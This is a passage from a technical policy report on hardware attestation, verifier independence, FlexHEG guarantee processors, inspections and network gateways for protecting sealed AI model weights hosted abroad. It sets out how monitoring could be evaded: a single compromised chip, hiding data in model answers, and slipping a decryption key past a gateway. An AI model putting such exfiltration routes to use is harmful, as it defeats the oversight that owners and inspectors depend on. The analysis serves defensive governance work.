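The closest existing scheme for chips comes from blockchain companies worried about physical attacks. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public registry that links the hardware identifiers of Intel and AMD processors to the buildings that house them. Several members check and sign each entry, and no member can approve or change one alone, according to an announcement by zkVerify (2025), a company that had just joined. Members can only add entries, so they cannot quietly delete old ones.

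Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that customers already implicitly trust the building that houses a chip. A registry entry makes that trust explicit. It is a shared endorsement of the chip's location, not of its key, and it adds to the chipmaker's certificate without replacing it. The chipmaker could therefore still revoke the certificate of a registered processor.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research prototype, combines the chipmaker's root of trust with one belonging to the data centre's operator. This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule, so a false machine can pass only with both roots, but the holder of either root can block a genuine one. This makes theft harder but gives the host another party to depend on.

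It would also do little for a model owner if the host state ran the data centre, because the suspected thief would then be the operator. Google's version has this limit too. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added a check against a public registry in which Google confirms that a given Intel machine belongs to it. That is useful to Google's customers, who trust Google to guard its machines. For servers in a ministry building, a neutral body would have to keep the registry and inspect the building. The inspectors who record a chip's key at enrolment could record its address on the same visit.

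### Evidence that comes with its own checker

Changing verifiers is difficult for a host in practice because each type of chip produces its evidence in a different format, and a verifier needs a separate code module for each one. Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker, has 11 of these modules. A flaw in one can compromise the checks for every other type of chip. The operator of a small neutral verifier might therefore decline to support an unusual machine.

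*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves the code that checks a machine's evidence out of the verifier. The machine sends its evidence with a small checking program, or with the name of one that the verifier can download. The verifier computes the program's fingerprint, runs the program in a sandbox that has no access to the verifier's keys, and reports the result along with the program's fingerprint and signer. A machine could send a program that approves everything, so the verifier's policy has to list the programs or signers it accepts.

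They built this as an extension to Trustee and wrote checking programs for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and for two kinds of software evidence that Trustee could not fully check. All five worked with the same unmodified verifier. Once a program was loaded, the Intel checks took about as long as Trustee's own, and the AMD check took less than 3 milliseconds longer when the verifier handled the heavy cryptography. They did not write a checking program for Nvidia's GPUs, which an AI server would need.

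Two details are useful to a host state. The machine can attach the chipmaker's certificates and other collateral to its request, so the checking program needs no internet access. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also used an independent verification library because Intel's was hard to convert. A verifier can therefore check Intel's evidence without running Intel's verification code.

TrustMee makes it easier to replace a verifier that closes, but the chipmaker still holds the power to vouch for its chips. Its security analysis assumes that the chipmaker's certificates are sound, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect false endorsements from a trusted issuer that an attacker has compromised. TrustMee could even give the chipmaker another way to stop the checks. The researchers expect the chipmaker to write and sign the checking program in most cases, and the signatures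 expire so that nobody can keep using a version with a known flaw. If a policy accepted only programs signed by Intel, Intel could stop the checks by not renewing its signature. The parties can avoid this by approving a program's exact fingerprint, or by signing it themselves after both have inspected the code.

### What new endorsers cannot do

The table compares these designs against the six ways a chipmaker could refuse to cooperate. Enrolment appears only once because it prevents the same kinds of refusal however many endorsers there are, although their number affects who can abuse it.

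| Chipmaker's lever | Joint verifier | Enrolment at delivery | Portable verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke certificates | Removed only if the rules let it overrule a revocation | Removed for enrolled chips | Remains |
| Let collateral lapse | Removed only if the rules accept expired files | Removed for enrolled chips on recorded software versions | Remains |
| Refuse to certify new machines | Remains | Remains, because the check at delivery relies on the chipmaker's certificate | Remains |
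| Withhold patches | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Close an online service or an account | Removed | Removed | Weakened, because changing verifiers is easier |
| Refuse replacement hardware | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Enrolment removes the most levers, including the quickest ways to stop a model that is already installed. The remaining levers work more slowly. A host can weaken two of them by buying and enrolling spare servers before any dispute, but it cannot obtain patches in advance for flaws that nobody has found yet.

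New endorsers can confirm that a chip is the one they checked, but they cannot fix its firmware. On Nvidia's recent GPUs, a security processor starts from code fixed in the chip and establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware may run, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. That chain accepts only Nvidia's signature, so the GPU would not load a fix the endorsers wrote.

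They also have little chance of finding flaws before an attacker does. Nvidia has published only part of the software behind its GPUs' confidential computing, and CENSUS could not rebuild Intel's TDX module from source. An endorser's signature therefore shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware matches an approved version, but not that the approved version is secure.

Enrolment does not fully protect against false machines either. CENSUS found that Intel can derive each server's private key, so Intel could impersonate an enrolled server without a new certificate. AMD can issue certificates for firmware that a chip has not yet installed, which suggests that it can also compute its chips' keys. Nvidia says it destroys its copies of the GPU's private key, but a model owner has to trust that it does.

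When a serious flaw appears and the chipmaker withholds the patch, the endorsers could try to make the flaw harder to exploit. The Fabricked attack, for example, required control of the software that manages the server's virtual machines. Such an attack would be much harder for the host's staff if inspectors made sure that the server ran only a version of this software that both parties had compiled. The host would have to give up some control over its own machines, and the measure would not help if the flaw could be exploited from inside a virtual machine or through the memory.

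Otherwise the model owner has to choose between stopping and releasing keys to machines with a known vulnerability. Fabricked and Mior came five months apart, so a host could still face this choice within half a year of losing the chipmaker's support, even if its endorsers had freed it from revocations and expired files.

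## Proposals for hardware that depends less on one chipmaker

Even if independent endorsers vouch for its chips, a host state still needs the chipmaker's firmware. To reduce that dependence, it could buy machines from several makers, use chips whose security design is public, put a separate processor in charge of the AI chip, or let inspectors guard the building. Buying from several makers and using inspectors are possible now, but the separate processor is probably years away. Each option gives someone new the power to block the model or leak its weights.

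### Machines from several makers

A host could run copies of the model on machines from different makers, so that one company's refusal would stop only some copies. In the earlier example, 223 of the 1,000 servers were still running 90 days after a refusal. If only half the servers used Nvidia's GPUs, about 610 would still be running 90 days after Nvidia refused.

This works only if the two halves share no essential supplier. A fleet that mixes Intel and AMD processors but uses Nvidia GPUs throughout would still stop if Nvidia refused. Mixing American suppliers also gives little protection against the US government, which could send each an order on the same day.

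A mixed fleet needs more software. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that runs one application across Intel's SGX, Arm's TrustZone and Sancus, a TEE for very small processors. According to the paper, each type of TEE needs its own version of the code and has its own methods of managing keys and attestation. The framework hides some of this work from developers, but the paper's examples are irrigation and smart-home systems. The owner of a large AI model would also have to test it on each type of accelerator and approve a separate loader for each.

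The greater drawback is that the weights are harder to keep secret. Every copy contains the same weights, so a thief only has to break the weakest maker's hardware. Suppose each maker's machines had an independent 10% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of a leak that year would be 19% with two makers and about 27% with three. Each additional maker is also another company that could certify a fake machine as genuine.

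The owner could limit this risk by treating the second fleet as a reserve. The key broker would release keys to those machines only if the first maker refused to cooperate, so a flaw in them would expose nothing before then. The host could use them for public models in the meantime. However, the broker would need a firm rule for recognising a refusal, or the owner could keep the reserve locked when the host needed it.

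### Attestation outside the United States

To protect itself against American orders, the host would need at least one chipmaker that the US government could not easily direct. Some TEEs come from outside the United States, including TrustZone, from the British company Arm, and Sancus, from researchers in Belgium, but neither is an AI accelerator. Arm also has a newer technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it more useful for devices outside data centres than for training the largest models. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so the root key would normally belong to the chip's manufacturer.

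The same paper compares TEEs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, and finds Nvidia's the most relevant to AI because it is on the accelerator itself. The comparison includes no Chinese accelerator, so it does not show whether such a chip could prove to a foreign model owner that the weights stay sealed. A host considering a Chinese product should find out whether the accelerator signs its own attestations, who holds the root key, and whether a verifier can check the signatures without the maker's online service.

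If a Chinese company held the root key, the Chinese government could pressure that company much as the US government can pressure Nvidia. A host with both Nvidia and Chinese machines would lose all its copies of a model only if both governments acted. But an American model owner might refuse to send weights to machines that a Chinese company could falsely certify, and the host would then have no second fleet for that model.

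### Open designs for the root of trust

A chip's root of trust depends on a small block of circuitry that protects the chip's identity key and checks its firmware at start-up. The open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for this block that anyone can study and chipmakers can build into their own products.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see good reasons to prefer hardware that depends less on one chipmaker. Commercial chipmakers hurry to release products, and their customers can't easily judge how secure those products are. Chipmakers also tend to build security functions deep into proprietary processors, which makes those functions hard for other companies to copy. A slower, open process with expert reviewers could produce a safer design.

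Publishing a design does not rule out a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They recommend that rival states review a design together and require a reason for every choice. Very suspicious states might insist on creating a new design jointly.

Even if a chip's design is perfect, the factory may make something different. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. An attacker could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap the silicon inside the package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can patch such changes after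 delivery.

Someone also has to certify each chip's key. An open design can show how the chip protects the key, but not whether the factory kept a copy or put a false key on its list. A company that builds Caliptra into its processor can still make itself the only party able to sign firmware and certificates. The host could then inspect its root of trust, but the company could still refuse to support it.

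The parties could start to share this power at the factory. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that every party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. This resembles enrolment at delivery but starts earlier, before anyone could swap a chip in transit.

### What factory inspections would catch

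Aarne and Petrie propose keeping representatives of each major bloc in the factories, with cameras and strict access controls. A different organisation would test the chips, and customers would receive them at random. Inspectors would also take perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for detailed tests and imaging.

If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of devices and an attacker has planted *n* bad ones, the chance of picking at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they sample one device in 1,000 and there are 1,000 bad ones, the chance is 63%. Sampling is therefore a useful deterrent against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to break a treaty on AI training.

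Sampling chips for imaging is a poor defence for model weights, because one bad chip may be enough to steal them and the chance of sampling that chip is only 0.1%. Random delivery helps more, since a host that buys 1% of production has only a 1% chance of receiving it. But if the host planted 100 bad chips, it would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one, and sampling would catch the scheme less than 10% of the time, even if imaging always revealed the change.

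### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Of these proposals, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) changes the hardware most. Petrie and Aarne developed it for the British research agency ARIA. It adds a guarantee processor, which monitors an AI accelerator and applies agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. Its main purpose is to let AI developers prove facts about their work, such as how much computation they used, without revealing the model.

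In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor sits on the path of all data entering and leaving the accelerator, possibly inside the network card. It needs to know little about how the accelerator works, so a company other than the accelerator's maker could supply it. A host state and a model owner could adapt this version as follows:

1. The parties jointly certify the guarantee processor's key when they assemble the device and close the enclosure.
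2. The key broker checks an attestation from the guarantee processor and sends it the key to the weights.
3. The guarantee processor decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator inside the enclosure.
4. It encrypts any sensitive data that leaves for another device.
5. If somebody opens the enclosure, the guarantee processor loses its own key and can no longer pass attestation.

The broker would then rely on the jointly certified key instead of the accelerator maker's certificates, so revoking those certificates would not stop the model. The accelerator would still need its maker's drivers and firmware. An enclosure would also make it harder to attach the devices that researchers used in the recent laboratory attacks.

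The enclosure could be tamper-evident, leaving marks for an inspector to find. It could also derive the secret key from its own physical properties, such as those of a conductive mesh in its walls, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. Or it could be tamper-responsive, with sensors that erase secrets or disable the accelerator, perhaps with a surge of voltage. Petrie and Aarne recommend permanent disablement when the aim is to enforce limits on future use. To prevent theft, they think it is enough to erase the data and keys and make sure that other parties find out. A host state should therefore prefer erasure, because a false alarm would lead to a restart and an inspection rather than the loss of an expensive accelerator.

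### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne estimate that outsiders could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. They expect adapting tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators to take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open guarantee processor to take 10 to 40. If chipmakers built the technology into new accelerators, those accelerators would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, but those parts might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

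The reports' target of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks very ambitious. A prototype measures an accelerator's power use, but as of April 2026 nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attacks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later.

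TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and a post by jonathan h advertised for engineers to design and prototype its product. IBM and Private Machines already sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Those devices protect small security processors, whereas an enclosure for one of Nvidia's B200 GPUs would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne also think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they could not estimate the cost per device.

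Repairs are another difficulty, since an enclosure is safest if nobody opens it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would be interrupted about once a month. Not every interruption means a broken part, but the host would need either spare GPUs inside the enclosure or an inspector present whenever someone opened it.

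### Who would approve updates

In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, a small group of major states or blocs approves updates to the guarantee processor. The processor's assemblers install the group's public keys, and it accepts an update only if every approver has signed it. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, but a majority can extend it, which prevents one approver from stalling the system by refusing to sign.

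This arrangement could be worse for a host state than the present one. Today's GPUs keep running public models whatever happens to their certificates. If a FlexHEG device stopped working when its update expired, a majority of approvers would have to agree every three months for the host to keep using it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which rival blocs could each disable much of the others' AI hardware by withholding operating licences, to force negotiations.

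They also describe rules that would suit a host much better. A licence could be valid if any one of several major states signed it, so the device would stop only if all of them refused. Requiring only one signature is much safer for operating licences than for endorsements, because a licence lets the device run but doesn't determine where the broker sends a key.

The parties could therefore require few approvals for permission to run and more for software changes that might expose the weights, but not so many that a single approver could block a security patch.

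Another option is to approve certain uses permanently. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might include running models that the approvers have found safe. A host state could ask for such a rule to cover its sealed model. However, approvers could not force a fix if somebody later found a flaw in the approved software. The host could still install one voluntarily, but the model owner would have to trust the host to do so.

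Aarne and Petrie describe something close to the bargain a host state wants. They write that one state could share a model with another's FlexHEG devices and be unable to retract it later, and that the recipient could use the model in complete privacy while the weights stayed protected. Forcing a developer to share would be harder, and they think it would need a trusted third party similar to an escrow agent. They expect states to enforce any duty to share through other means. FlexHEG might therefore stop an owner from taking a model back, but the host would still need an agreement to get it.

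### Processors from rival blocs

States that cannot agree on one guarantee processor could use two. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains one processor from each of two rival blocs and locks if the processors' outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to steal the weights, because the other would not produce the same output. But either bloc could lock the device by supplying a processor that deliberately gives wrong outputs.

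Petrie and Aarne mention the option of using three processors and settling disagreements by majority vote. One faulty processor could then neither approve a false result nor block a correct one. The parties would need a third maker that neither bloc controlled. Each extra processor would also raise costs. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, security hardware rises from 5% to 10% of an AI chip's cost when a second set is added.

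The blocs could also build enclosures for each other's chips. That would suit a sealed model, because the owner's side has the strongest reason to build an enclosure that the host cannot open. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting each bloc build the other's guarantee processor, since the maker could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other side's chips. A host might therefore accept the owner's enclosure but insist on a processor that both sides had checked.

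### Guarding the building together

The laboratory attacks are already a reason to have a neutral party supervise the building. That supervision could also replace part of the cryptographic proof, so the model owner would rely less on a chip's signature to know whether the host had tampered with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible today, FlexHEG as needing research, and cryptographic control of AI training by several parties as speculative.

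The paper argues that chips do not have to be impossible to tamper with. It recommends the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and records so that a state leaves evidence if it cheats by diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protections on an AI chip, but attacking thousands would cost too much because it would have to work on each one individually.

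That argument works well for a treaty on AI training, because a state would need many chips to break the treaty. The argument is much weaker for sealed weights, which a state might steal with one compromised device before an inspector's next visit. Guards would therefore have to keep the host's staff away from the hardware at all times.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this kind of continuous supervision, with on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Its commentary notes that the IAEA increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

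These proposals aim to restrict AI, so a host state would have to change some of their terms. Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in gathering chips in a few monitored buildings, because somebody can cut the power to a whole building from one place. The draft treaty requires operators to switch off hardware if inspectors cannot be sure how it is being used. A host state should keep control of the power supply and let inspectors do no more than report problems to the broker.

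Even then, a government that supplied all the guards could cut off the model by recalling them, because the owner would want the broker to stop releasing keys once nobody was watching the servers. To reduce this risk, the parties could recruit guards from several neutral countries and require a long notice period. The host could still expel the guards, but it would then lose the model at the next restart.

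Guards could make the chipmaker's certificates unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements taken outside a chip might be enough to monitor one with no built-in security, but they leave open whether this would work in every case. If it did, a host could use accelerators without attestation, including ones from outside the United States. The owner would have to trust the guards completely, because the chip would not protect the weights from anyone who got past them.

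### Watching the cables

Guards would also have to stop stolen data from leaving over the network. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. It computes fingerprints of the traffic so an auditor can later demand the original data and check it. It also alters message timing and rewrites parts of the headers, where somebody could hide information. Optical splitters let each side observe the other's equipment, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

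Some hidden messages would still get through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that somebody could hide tens of megabits per second in the model's answers if a cluster of 100,000 GPUs was fully used. At 10 megabits per second, stealing one terabyte of weights would take about nine days. A host with 8,000 GPUs would produce fewer answers, so the same theft would take about four months.

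However, a thief who already had the encrypted files would need only the key. A typical key is 256 bits long and could pass through the gateway in less than a thousandth of a second. The gateway would therefore protect the weights only if no encrypted copy existed outside the building. Inspectors might have to carry the files in on disks instead of sending them over the host's network as usual.

Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation and called for a hardware demonstration. They expect the demonstration to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Guards would probably cost a host much more over time, because this arrangement would need labour-intensive physical inspection around the clock.

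The table compares the designs, assuming that the verifier and key broker follow the agreed rules.

| Design | Who can block access | Who could leak the weights | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines from several makers | Each maker, for its own share of the machines; a government that can direct all of them | Any one maker, or a host that breaks the weakest hardware | TEEs from several makers, and a research framework that runs small applications across three types |
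| Chips with an open root of trust | Whoever signs the firmware and certificates | The factory, whoever certifies the keys, or a host that breaks the chip | Published designs from OpenTitan and Caliptra |
| FlexHEG with several approvers | Enough approvers to let an update or licence lapse | Enough approvers acting together, or a host that defeats the enclosure | Design reports, a prototype that measures power use, and early commercial work on enclosures |
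| Paired processors from rival blocs | Either bloc | Both blocs acting together, or a host that defeats the enclosure | A concept |
| Jointly guarded building | The states that supply the guards, by recalling them | Guards who help the host, or a host that gets past them | Inspection methods from nuclear agreements, and a simulated network gateway |
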